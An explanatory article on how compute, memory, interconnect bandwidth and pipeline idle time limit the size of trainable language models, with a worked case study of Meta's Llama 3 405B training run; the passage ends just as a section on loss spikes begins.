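# Hardware and Interconnect Limits on the Size of Trainable AI Models

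## What a training run computes, stores and moves

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and developers train them on trillions of tokens. Training such a model on a single chip would take centuries, and the model would not fit in the chip's memory. Developers therefore spread the calculation over thousands of chips, which must exchange results continually and keep working for weeks or months.

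Hardware limits the size of a trainable model in several ways. The amount of arithmetic the chips can do before the deadline limits the product of parameters and training tokens. Memory capacity determines the minimum number of chips needed to train the model. As the cluster grows, the links between chips determine how much of their arithmetic capacity is wasted, and on long runs hardware faults and numerical instability reduce the useful arithmetic further. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, and the running example below is the H100, from 2022. Google trains on its own chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

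### One training step

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers in which nearly all the computation is matrix multiplication. Training repeats one step, often millions of times, with a new batch of text each time.

Each training step begins with the forward pass. The chips turn every token into a vector (a list of numbers) and send it through the layers, each of which multiplies it by that layer's weights and produces intermediate results, called activations. The model then outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the software compares these with the actual text to get the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and calculates a gradient for every weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. This calculation needs the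 activations, so the chips must either keep them or compute them again. Finally, the optimiser updates the weights. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and uses both to calculate how much to change the weight.

Each training step needs the weights that the previous step produced. In synchronous training, the normal method for large runs, all chips must finish a step before any can start the next, so one slow chip or connection delays the whole run. Kim, Satchanov and colleagues (2026), in *TRANSIT*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 64 H100s in 16 servers. When they cut one server's network connection from 400 to 100 gigabits per second, the throughput of the whole job fell by half.

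A failed chip is worse than a slow one because the other chips cannot continue without its results. Developers therefore periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimiser's averages from which the run can restart. A crash loses the work done since the last checkpoint and the time needed to restart.

### The budget equation

The unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation; FLOP/s is the rate. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass costs twice that. As *CWM* (2025) explains in a short derivation, every matrix multiplication of the forward pass has two counterparts in the backward pass, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient of the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs. That makes 6N per token, and for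 D tokens:

work ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) used this estimate, which has become standard. It leaves out the attention calculation that compares tokens with one another, which has no weights of its own. As a fraction of the estimate, the omitted computation is roughly the length of the text sequence divided by twelve times the model's width (the length of its token vectors). For a width of 16,384, this is 4 per cent with sequences of 8,192 tokens and two thirds with sequences of 131,072 tokens, so the formula fits ordinary pre-training much better than training on very long documents.

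The equation above is for a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative sub-networks ("experts"), and each token passes through only a few. N then counts only the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token, but memory must still hold all the model's parameters.

On the supply side stand the number of chips, their peak rate, the time available and a correction for waste. The correction is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), a measure that Google introduced in its paper on the language model PaLM: observed throughput as a share of what the same system would reach if it spent its whole peak rate on the model's necessary calculations. The two sides together give the budget equation:

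6 × N × D = chips × peak rate × MFU × time

*Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model (Austin et al., Google DeepMind, 2025), calculates the training time for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. Training on about 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With 8,960 TPUs at 4.59 × 10^14 FLOP/s each and an MFU of 40 per cent, the run takes 3.8 million seconds, or 44 days.

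The practical maximum for MFU is well below 100 per cent, so 40 per cent is better than it sounds. H100s usually reach only 80 to 85 per cent of their claimed peak, according to *All About Rooflines* in How To Scale Your Model. Many runs also discard activations to save memory and then recompute them. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts this as an extra forward pass, which raises the work done per token from the necessary 6N to 8N. A run that recomputes everything therefore cannot exceed 75 per cent MFU, even if no chip ever idles.

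Now hold the cluster and the deadline constant and solve for the data:

D = (chips × peak rate × MFU × time) / (6 × N)

For a fixed amount of compute, the number of training tokens is inversely proportional to the number of parameters. The 44-day run above could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, or one with 140 billion on 7.5 trillion. A dense model with one trillion parameters could train on about one trillion tokens, or roughly one per parameter.

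If parameters and training tokens grow in proportion, the computation grows with the square of the model's size. Shazeer (2025) gave two examples in a keynote at the Hot Chips conference. Training a billion parameters on a billion tokens in one day takes roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, which is within reach of one early cloud TPU. Training a hundred billion parameters on a hundred billion tokens in one week takes 10^17 FLOP/s, which requires a supercomputer.

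### How to divide the budget

The budget equation allows any mix of parameters and tokens, but some mixes produce a much better model than others. The standard reference on the best mix, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), starts from the point that a developer usually knows in advance how many chips are available and for how long. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one series they chose nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each and used the equation to set the number of tokens. For every budget, the final loss had a clear minimum at an intermediate model size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones were trained on too little text.

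The lowest points indicated that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This is called the Chinchilla rule, after the model trained to test it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, used the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0.

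This overturned the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. Under the Chinchilla rule, both grow about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's group traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the corrections to the weights shrink during a run. Kaplan's group had used one schedule length for all runs, which made training on less data look less effective than it was.

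With D = 20N, training takes 120N² FLOP, so the compute budget determines the model size. The 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP above would train a model of about 230 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens. For a trillion parameters, Hoffmann's group projected 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP and 21.2 trillion tokens. These projections are approximate. For a 175-billion-parameter model, the group's paper gives 3.7 trillion tokens in a table and 4.2 trillion in the text, and it had only two comparable runs at large scale. The ratio has held up under re-analysis, though. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts behind the rule were ambiguous by up to 15.2 per cent, refitted the law under three readings of them and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

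Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 70B had over 200, and the 8-billion-parameter version had roughly 1,900 by the count in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The Chinchilla rule minimises the loss for a given amount of *training* compute, but a larger model also needs more compute for every token it generates once in use. A company that will answer enormous numbers of requests can therefore spend less over a model's lifetime by training a smaller one for longer. The loss suffers little at first. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) fits a curve to the Chinchilla results by which 200 tokens per parameter raises the loss by only about 3 per cent over the best split of the same compute. Hardware constraints can have the same effect, and Kaplan and colleagues remarked in 2020 that they were why researchers usually train smaller models for longer than is compute-efficient.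 A parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how large a run was.

### What memory must hold

An AI chip keeps its working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mounted beside the processor; an H100 has 80 gigabytes. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, asked why a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose weights take only 3 gigabytes, would not train on a GPU with 32. Their accounting, for Adam and the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, goes like this per parameter:

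| Item | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Second copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The chips do the heavy multiplication with the 16-bit weights because that is faster. The corrections are often too small to change a 16-bit weight, so the optimiser applies them to the 32-bit copy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needs 24 gigabytes before it processes any tokens. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same figure of 16 bytes per parameter, but the figure depends on the optimiser and the number formats. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, used an optimiser called Adafactor for their models above a billion parameters because memory was limited.

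At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of 5 billion parameters would fill the memory of one H100. A trillion parameters would take 16 terabytes, the full memory of 200 H100s.

Activations take additional memory, which grows with both the model and the amount of text being processed. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens, Rajbhandari and colleagues put them at 60 gigabytes, more than twice the rest. Recomputing activations instead of storing them all reduces this to about 8 gigabytes but requires 33 per cent more arithmetic. Engineers call this activation checkpointing, which is unrelated to the saved checkpoints from which a run restarts. Temporary buffers take several more gigabytes. In extreme cases, the group's runs failed with over 30 per cent of memory still free, because the free space was split into pieces too small to use.

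The simplest way to use many chips is to give each one a full copy of the training state, but this wastes most of a cluster's memory on duplicates. Rajbhandari and colleagues proposed sharding the state instead, so that each chip stores only its own slice of the optimiser's data, the gradients and, if necessary, the weights, and fetches other slices when it needs them. Sharding the optimiser's data and the gradients adds no traffic between chips, but sharding the weights too increases traffic by about half. With all three sharded, 1,024 GPUs with 32 gigabytes of memory each could hold a trillion-parameter model, using 16 gigabytes per GPU. They noted that training it on such a cluster might take more than a year, which made the compute budget the obstacle rather than memory.

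Memory, rather than arithmetic, can also determine how many GPUs a run needs. Llama 4 Scout, in the configuration used by Kim and colleagues, needs 4.3 terabytes of GPU memory and therefore 64 H100s, even if the developer does not need that much computing power. Their system moves part of the training state to the servers' ordinary memory, which is larger but slower. It can train the model on as few as half as many GPUs while keeping over 90 per cent of the throughput per GPU. This lets a developer with fewer GPUs train the model, but the run takes longer.

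### Arithmetic intensity

A processor can only multiply numbers that have reached it from memory. A calculation's compute time is the amount of arithmetic divided by the chip's arithmetic rate, and its transfer time is the number of bytes moved divided by the memory bandwidth. A well-written program computes and transfers data at the same time, so the longer of the two times determines how long the calculation takes. Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations per byte moved. When it is below a ratio specific to each chip, part of the chip is idle while data arrive.

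For the H100, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, put this ratio at about 299. At 8-bit precision the chip can do 10^15 multiply-accumulates per second (one multiplication plus one addition, hence two FLOP), and its memory delivers 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second. Suppose it multiplies a matrix of a rows and b columns by one of b rows and c columns. This takes a × b × c multiply-accumulates. At one byte per number, the chip reads ab + bc bytes and writes ac. Dividing the operations by the bytes gives

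intensity = 1 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

When all three sides have the same length s, the intensity is s/3, so s must be about 896 to reach 299. Multiplying smaller square matrices leaves the H100 partly idle, however well the software is written. This minimum size hardly changes at 16 bits, because the chip does half as many operations per second and each number takes twice as many bytes.

Splitting the work into smaller pieces lowers its intensity. A multiplication with sides of 896 is just large enough to keep one H100 busy. If it is divided over eight chips by cutting each side in half, every chip has a block with sides of 448 and an intensity of 149, so it runs at half speed and the eight chips do the work of four. If only one side is cut, into eight, each block measures 112 by 896 by 896, the intensity drops to 90, and the chips run at 30 per cent of full speed. This is why large runs cut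 the work along several dimensions together. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that, for a given number of chips, cube-shaped pieces move the least data.

In a real model, the weight matrices are many thousands wide, so the short side is usually the number of tokens a chip handles at one time, and the intensity roughly equals that number. From this, How To Scale Your Model concludes that it takes about 240 tokens per copy of the weights to keep a TPU busy, and close to 300 for a GPU. A mixture of experts makes these numbers harder to reach because the tokens are divided among the experts, and each expert processes only a share.

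### Four ways to split a model

The batch of tokens, the width of a layer, the stack of layers and the set of experts can each be split across devices. Each kind of split has its own name and requires different communication between the devices.

| Parallelism | What it divides | What the chips send | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch; every group of chips has a copy of the model | Gradients | Once per step |
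| Tensor | The matrices within a layer | Partial results for every token | In every layer, forward and backward |
| Pipeline | The stack of layers | Activations, to the chip with the next layers | At each boundary between groups of layers, forward and backward |
| Expert | The experts within a layer | Activations, to the chip with the chosen expert | In every layer that has experts |

Data and tensor parallelism both rely on the all-reduce, an exchange after which every chip in a group holds the sum of all their results. In the usual method, each chip first collects and adds up one slice of the total, then passes its finished slice to the others. Each chip sends nearly twice the size of the data and receives the same amount, and this hardly changes with the number of chips in the group.

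In data parallelism, chips exchange large amounts of data but do so infrequently. A chip responsible for a billion parameters has 2 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients and so must send about 4 gigabytes per step. It can send much of this during the backward pass, because the gradients of the last layers are ready while it is still computing those of the first.

Tensor parallelism leaves less opportunity to overlap communication with computation. Each chip holds part of a matrix and computes only part of a sum, and the next multiplication can't start until the full sum is available. Rajbhandari and colleagues tested a 40-billion-parameter model split this way across two servers, and their GPUs ran at less than 5 per cent of peak performance.

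Pipeline parallelism sends little data, only one vector per token at each boundary, but it leaves processors idle for part of each step. The last group of layers waits for the first tokens to arrive, and the first group waits for the gradients to come back. Engineers call this idle time the bubble. To shrink it, developers cut the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle share is (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m). Sixteen stages are idle 48 per cent of the time with 16 microbatches and about 10 per cent with 128. But smaller microbatches have a lower arithmetic intensity, so the processors run less efficiently while they are working. Newer schedules avoid some of the idle time, for instance by delaying the calculation of weight gradients until a stage would otherwise be idle, but they use more memory.

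Expert parallelism also sends one vector per token per layer if each token goes to one expert, and more if it goes to several. The destination depends on the text. If many tokens go to the same expert, the other chips must wait for that expert's chip.

### Two networks

This traffic travels over two kinds of network, one much faster than the other. A scale-up network, such as Nvidia's NVLink, joins a small group of chips inside a server or rack. A scale-out network, which uses InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins the servers into a cluster. *Chip Specifications*, a table from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists an H100's bandwidth as 450 gigabytes per second to the other seven chips in its server and 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second to the rest of the cluster. The 4 gigabytes of gradient traffic above take 9 milliseconds over the scale-up network and 80 milliseconds over the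 scale-out network.

Tensor parallelism nearly always stays inside the scale-up group, and expert parallelism benefits from staying there. Data and pipeline parallelism can use the slower network between groups. The size of the scale-up group therefore limits how finely a developer can practically split a layer, so Nvidia's move from groups of 8 GPUs to racks of 72 matters for training as well as for inference speed.

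The test from the previous section also works for links, using the chip's peak rate divided by the link's bandwidth. The ratios below are based on SemiAnalysis' 16-bit figures for the B200 in the system the firm lists.

| FLOP per byte needed to keep the chip busy | H100 | B200 (its successor) |
|---|---|---|
| Own memory | 295 | 281 |
| Scale-up link | 2,200 | 2,500 |
| Scale-out link | 19,800 | 45,000 |

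Memory and NVLink kept up with the faster processor, but the connection to the cluster stayed at 400 gigabits per second, so its bandwidth relative to compute fell by more than half. The direct links between Google's chips have also fallen behind. MaxText's *Customizing model configs for TPUs* gives a ratio of 2,550 operations per byte for the v5p and 5,100 for its successor, Trillium. Google's *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)* gives about 11,500 for the generation after that. Each new chip therefore has to do more arithmetic per byte received to avoid waiting for data.

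The discussion so far concerns bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a link can carry. Transfer time also depends on latency, the delay before the first byte arrives, which is the same for short and long messages. A transfer takes the latency plus the size divided by the bandwidth. Gradients travel in large blocks, so latency adds little to their transfer time. The partial results of tensor parallelism are smaller, and they shrink further as a developer splits the layers over more chips, while the latency per message stays the same. Extra cables add bandwidth but do not reduce latency. Layers and steps must also run in sequence, so these delays add up over the whole run. Training Llama 3 70B with a batch of about 4 million tokens took about 3.75 million steps, which leaves one second per step in the 44-day example.

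Batch size also affects how much bandwidth training needs. In data parallelism, the backward pass does 4 FLOP per parameter for each token, while the all-reduce sends about 4 bytes per parameter regardless of the number of tokens. The arithmetic takes longer than the exchange only if the number of tokens per copy of the model exceeds the ratio in the last row of the table, which is close to 20,000 for an H100 at its peak rate. A batch of 4 million tokens is therefore enough for about 200 copies. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would have to spread each copy over 50 chips using the other three methods, or use a larger batch.

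Larger batches proportionally reduce the number of updates needed only up to the critical batch size, which is measured in tokens per update. Kaplan and colleagues put it at 1 to 2 million tokens for the largest models they could train in 2020, and it rises as the loss falls.

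## Llama 3 405B: how a cluster of 16,384 chips set the model's size and data

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,384 H100s, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 50 times as much as the largest Llama 2 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the scaling experiments, the model's layout on the cluster and the measured training speed, so the run shows how limits on compute, memory and bandwidth act together on a real machine.

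### From the budget to the model

The published figures fit the budget equation, since 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens is 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP. At the 400 teraFLOP/s (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) that Meta measured per chip, 16,384 chips would need 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days. The actual run took longer. Meta added chips during the run, and 8,192 chips, at the 430 teraFLOP/s each reached, would need 125 days for the same work. Interruptions took up somewhat less than a tenth of the elapsed time.

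Meta took its compute budget as given and chose the model's size and amount of training data to fit. Following the method of Hoffmann and colleagues, it trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters with budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. The optimal number of training tokens grew with compute to the power 0.53. Meta extrapolated this trend to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens.

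Meta extrapolated to a training budget 3,800 times the largest one in its experiments, so an error of 0.01 in the fitted exponent would change the recommended number of tokens by 9 per cent. The published coefficients give about 10.5 trillion tokens, which doesn't match Meta's result, and rounding explains only part of the difference. But a moderate error would raise the loss only slightly, because the loss curves became flatter around their lowest points as the budget grew. Meta gives this as its reason for accepting 405 billion parameters.

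The model has about 39 training tokens per parameter, nearly twice the Chinchilla ratio. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a model with 560 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens. In Meta's fit to its own data, the optimal number of training tokens grows slightly faster than the optimal number of parameters, so the best ratio rises with compute. Meta's new tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, also fits an average of 3.94 characters of English into each token, up from 3.17 for Llama 2, so the same compute covers 24 per cent more text.

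The cluster determines the model's size by limiting the compute available for training. With half as many chips running for the same time, the optimal model under Meta's scaling exponent would have had about 290 billion parameters and been trained on about 11 trillion tokens.

Meta also used the small runs to forecast the finished model's test scores. It first related training compute to the probability that models assigned to correct answers, then related that probability to test scores, using the Llama 2 models as additional data. For ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low.

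### Fitting it into memory

At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of a model with 405 billion parameters takes 6.5 terabytes, the full memory of 81 H100s. Activations add much more. Meta's *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024) puts the model and its activations at more than 700 terabytes, or about 43 gigabytes for each of 16,384 chips. Meta gives no breakdown, but duplicate copies of the same data probably account for part of the total. In the main stage of training, the cluster held 128 copies of the model, and their 16-bit weights alone take 104 terabytes.

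Each copy of the model occupied 128 chips, so each chip held 3.2 billion parameters. At the full 16 bytes per parameter, these would fill 51 of the chip's 80 gigabytes. Meta therefore used the sharding that Rajbhandari and colleagues had proposed and spread the optimiser's data over the 128 copies, which reduced that data from 38 gigabytes per chip to 0.3. Meta kept each chip's weights in place between the forward and backward passes, because fetching them again would have added traffic.

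Meta's software also freed memory as soon as the calculation no longer needed its contents. This left enough room to train on sequences of 8,192 tokens without recomputing activations.

### Eight chips to a layer, sixteen groups of layers

Meta used three main layouts. In each row of the table, the four kinds of parallelism multiply to the number of chips.

| Chips | Tensor | Context | Pipeline | Data | Tokens per sequence | TeraFLOP/s per chip | MFU |
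|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 128 | 8,192 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 131,072 | 380 | 38% |

The combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism comes from *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, a paper from a group at Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft. Megatron-LM is Nvidia's training software. The group recommended using tensor parallelism across up to all the GPUs in a server, then adding pipeline stages across servers until the model fits in memory, then using data parallelism for the remaining chips. They ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s, the predecessor of the H100, using 8-way tensor parallelism, 64 pipeline stages and six copies of the model.

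The group also tested the main alternative, which shards everything, including the weights, but splits no layers. With a 175-billion-parameter model and a fixed batch size, going from 384 to 1,536 GPUs cut the alternative's speed from 144 to 44 teraFLOP/s per GPU, while the combined scheme slowed only from 153 to 141. The test somewhat understates what sharding can do, since developers can combine it with tensor parallelism, but it shows that sharding alone slows sharply when each chip has little text to process.

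*Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie et al., 2025) explains how Meta arrived at its numbers, starting from the batch size. Meta began the run with 4 million tokens per step for stability, doubled this early on, and doubled it again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. The final batch was 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or one sequence for every eight of the 16,384 chips. Data parallelism alone therefore could not have kept every chip busy, and at least eight chips had to work on each sequence.

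Each of Meta's servers also holds eight chips, so tensor parallelism across more than eight would have had to use the slower network between servers. The batch size ruled out smaller groups, which left eight as the only good choice.

Sharding the weights over the remaining chips would have been simpler than adding a pipeline, but the network was too slow. During the forward pass, a chip would have received 2 bytes for each weight and used that weight to do 2 FLOP for each of 8,192 tokens, or 8,192 FLOP per byte. An H100 on this network has to do about 19,800 FLOP per byte to avoid waiting for data, so the transfers would have taken more than twice as long as the arithmetic. Chu and colleagues therefore chose pipeline parallelism, with 16 stages so that the model would fit into memory.

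### Where the traffic goes

The formulas in the Megatron-LM paper give a rough estimate of how much data each chip sent. In the main layout, a chip shared about eight layers with the seven other chips in its server and processed 16 microbatches of one sequence each per step. For every microbatch, each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each all-reduce sums a vector of 16,384 numbers for each of 8,192 tokens, or 268 megabytes at 16 bits per number, and each chip sends 1.75 times that amount. Over eight layers and 16 microbatches, this comes to 240 gigabytes per chip per step.

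| Parallelism | Gigabytes sent per chip and step | Seconds over NVLink (450 GB/s) | Seconds over the cluster network (50 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 240 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| Data | 19 | – | 0.4 |
| Pipeline | 9 | – | 0.2 |

The data-parallel figure counts gradients at 32 bits, because Meta added them up at that precision for accuracy, and updated weights at 16 bits. The pipeline figure assumes that each of the eight chips in a server sends a different eighth of the activations to the next server. Megatron-LM introduced this method because all eight chips hold identical results at that point.

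A training step took about 6.2 seconds. It would have taken more than ten if the tensor-parallel traffic had used the cluster network. Running the gradient exchange over slow links adds much less time, because Meta could do most of that exchange during the backward pass.

Tensor parallelism accounts for about 90 per cent of the traffic in this estimate. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured share of more than 99 per cent in GPT models with 39 to 145 billion parameters. Gradients made up a larger part of the total for Llama 3 because each copy of the model processed only 16 sequences per step, and the size of the gradients does not depend on the amount of text.

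Bandwidth varied across the cluster's network. Two servers shared a rack, and 192 racks formed a pod of 3,072 chips, within which any chip could communicate at full speed. Eight pods formed the full cluster of 24,000 chips, but the links between pods had only a seventh of the bandwidth needed for all chips to use them at full speed. Llama 3's 16,384 chips took up at least six pods, but one copy of the model needed just 16 servers, so a pipeline could easily stay inside a pod. Meta set its scheduling software to keep tensor-parallel traffic within a rack and pipeline traffic within a zone of the network, and to let only data-parallel traffic cross between buildings.

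### The idle time of a pipeline

Suppose a pipeline has p stages, and each stage takes time t to run the forward and backward pass of one microbatch. With m microbatches, each stage works for m × t per step and is idle for (p − 1) × t while the pipeline fills and empties, so the step lasts (m + p − 1) × t. The idle time divided by the step time is the idle share from the previous section, (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m).

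With four stages and eight microbatches, each stage works for eight units of time and waits for three, so it is idle for 3/11, or 27 per cent, of the step. If the batch is not divided, m is 1 and only one stage works at a time, so the idle share is 1 − 1/p, the value Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give for this case.

Published figures for the bubble are easy to misread because researchers define it in two ways. *GPipe* (2018), an early paper on pipeline parallelism, uses the formula above. The Megatron-LM paper and *Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism* (2022) instead divide the waiting time by the working time, which gives (p − 1)/m. For 16 stages and 16 microbatches, the first definition gives 48 per cent and the second gives 94 per cent for the same delay. *GPipe* also reports that the bubble was negligible in its experiments with at least four microbatches per stage, although with four per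 stage the formula gives almost 20 per cent for a long pipeline.

Meta trained Llama 3 with 16 pipeline stages and 16 microbatches. The two numbers matched because the cluster had one sequence for every eight chips and each stage used eight chips, so a copy of the model always received as many sequences as it had stages. A simple pipeline would therefore have been idle about half the time whether Meta used 8, 16 or 32 stages.

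Meta avoided most of this loss with interleaving, another technique from the Megatron-LM paper. Instead of giving each server a block of eight consecutive layers, it gave it about eight single layers from different parts of the model, such as every sixteenth layer. The first microbatch then reaches the last server after 15 single layers instead of 15 blocks of eight. If each server holds v separate pieces, the waiting time shrinks by a factor of v:

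idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + v × m)

With p = 16, v = 8 and m = 16, this is 10 per cent. The activations now pass between servers eight times as often, but pipeline traffic is light enough for this to be worthwhile.

The pipeline also affected the model's number of layers. Meta originally planned 128, eight for each of the 16 stages. But the first stage also had to turn tokens into vectors and store activations for more microbatches than the others, so it ran short of memory. The last stage also had to calculate the output probabilities and the loss, so the others had to wait for it. Meta removed one layer from each of these two stages, leaving 126. Based on the dimensions in Meta's paper, each layer has about 3.2 billion parameters, so a 128-layer model would have had about 412 billion.

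Megatron-LM's interleaved schedule only works when the number of microbatches is a multiple of the number of stages. Meta changed the batch size during the run, so it wrote a version without this restriction.

### Training on long documents

Meta first trained the model on sequences of 8,192 tokens. It then lengthened them in six stages to about 131,000, training on about 800 billion more tokens. It left the longer sequences to the end because the computation attention requires grows with the square of the sequence length. At 380 teraFLOP/s per chip, this part of the training takes between four and six days, depending on how much of it uses the full length.

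The batch stayed at 16 million tokens, or only 128 sequences at the full length. With the previous layout, each of the 128 copies of the model would have received one sequence, and even an interleaved pipeline would have been idle 65 per cent of the time. More tensor parallelism would have put the heaviest traffic on the cluster network. Adding pipeline stages would not have solved the problem either, because a longer pipeline needs more microbatches to stay busy.

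Meta instead used context parallelism, which splits each sequence across several groups of chips. Sixteen groups shared each sequence, so each group again handled 8,192 tokens, and the number of copies of the model fell from 128 to 8. Each copy now received 16 sequences, and the pipeline worked as before.

Attention compares each token with earlier tokens, so a chip with the end of a sequence has more work than a chip with the beginning. To balance the work, Meta cut each sequence into 32 pieces and gave each chip two, pairing the first with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Before calculating attention, the chips exchange vectors called keys and values, which describe the tokens in their pieces. They must wait for this exchange, but Llama 3 has only 8 sets of keys and values for its 128 attention heads, so the messages are fairly small. The arithmetic also grows faster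 than the traffic as sequences get longer.

One imbalance between chips remained because Meta packed several documents into one sequence and computed attention only within each document. A sequence of short documents therefore needed much less arithmetic than a sequence filled by one long document, and chips with less work often had to wait for the others.

### Why utilisation was about 40 per cent

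MFU was 43 per cent on 8,192 chips, 41 per cent on 16,384, and 38 per cent in the long-context stage. *RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives 38 per cent for the whole run, which is too low for most of it.

Meta attributes the drop from 43 to 41 per cent to the smaller batch per copy. It doubled the number of copies but kept the batch at 16 million tokens, so each copy had 16 microbatches instead of 32. The pipeline formula supports this explanation. Halving the microbatches raises the idle share from 5.5 to 10.5 per cent. That difference alone would lower the speed from 430 to about 408 teraFLOP/s, and Meta measured 400.

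By the same calculation, if the cluster doubled to 32,768 chips and the batch stayed the same, each copy of the model would have eight microbatches and its pipeline would be idle 19 per cent of the time. The larger cluster would therefore do at most 1.8 times the work. A developer can avoid this loss by using a larger batch, but only up to the critical batch size.

Idle time in the pipeline accounts for only a small part of the missing 60 per cent. The calculations for one step would take 2.5 seconds at the H100's full rate, and about 3 seconds at the 80 to 85 per cent of peak that H100s usually reach. Tensor-parallel traffic adds roughly half a second, and the pipeline bubble adds slightly more than that. This leaves almost 2 of the 6.2 seconds unexplained. One likely contributor, which Chu and colleagues mention, is that the chips cannot overlap any of the pipeline's transfers with arithmetic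 when there are only as many microbatches as stages. Attention, operations limited by memory bandwidth, and waiting for slower chips probably account for much of the rest. Throughput also varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day because the chips ran more slowly in the midday heat.

Other large dense runs reached similar utilisation. Narayanan, the first author of the Megatron-LM paper, reports 41 per cent in his slides for the training of Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B on 6,144 GPUs, with 8-way tensor parallelism and 12 pipeline stages. The Megatron-LM paper reports 52 per cent for its trillion-parameter model, but this counts the recomputation of activations as useful work. Excluding recomputation, the figure is 39 per cent.

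### Why Meta chose a dense model

By 2024, mixtures of experts were a well-known way to get more parameters for the same arithmetic. Meta chose a dense model instead "to maximize training stability", and for the same reason preferred simpler methods for the later training that turned the model into an assistant. The run was very stable, with few sudden jumps in the loss and none that required Meta to intervene. The dense design may have helped, but so may the small initial batch and the 32-bit gradients, and Meta did not train a mixture of experts of this size for comparison.

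Most later frontier models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Meta switched to this design with Llama 4. By the budget equation, if a model with 405 billion parameters used only a tenth of them for each token, training on 15.6 trillion tokens would take 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Meta's cluster could finish in a week at the same utilisation. The training state would still take 6.5 terabytes, though, and sending tokens to the right experts would add traffic between chips that Llama 3 did not have.

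According to @Scale, Meta's engineering conference series, pre-training for Llama 4 used 100,000 GPUs, six times as many as Llama 3. With Llama 3's batch of 2,048 sequences, that would be almost 50 GPUs per sequence.

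## Loss spikes in long runs: OPT-175B, PaLM, Kimi K2 and Apertus

During a normal run, the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, with small fluctuations between batches. A loss spike is a sudden jump above this curve. The loss may return to its old level within a few steps, or it may stay high or keep rising, in which case engineers say the run has diverged. Spikes can happen even when every chip works correctly, because an optimiser update can make the model worse. Chips that return wrong numbers without raising an error can also cause them.

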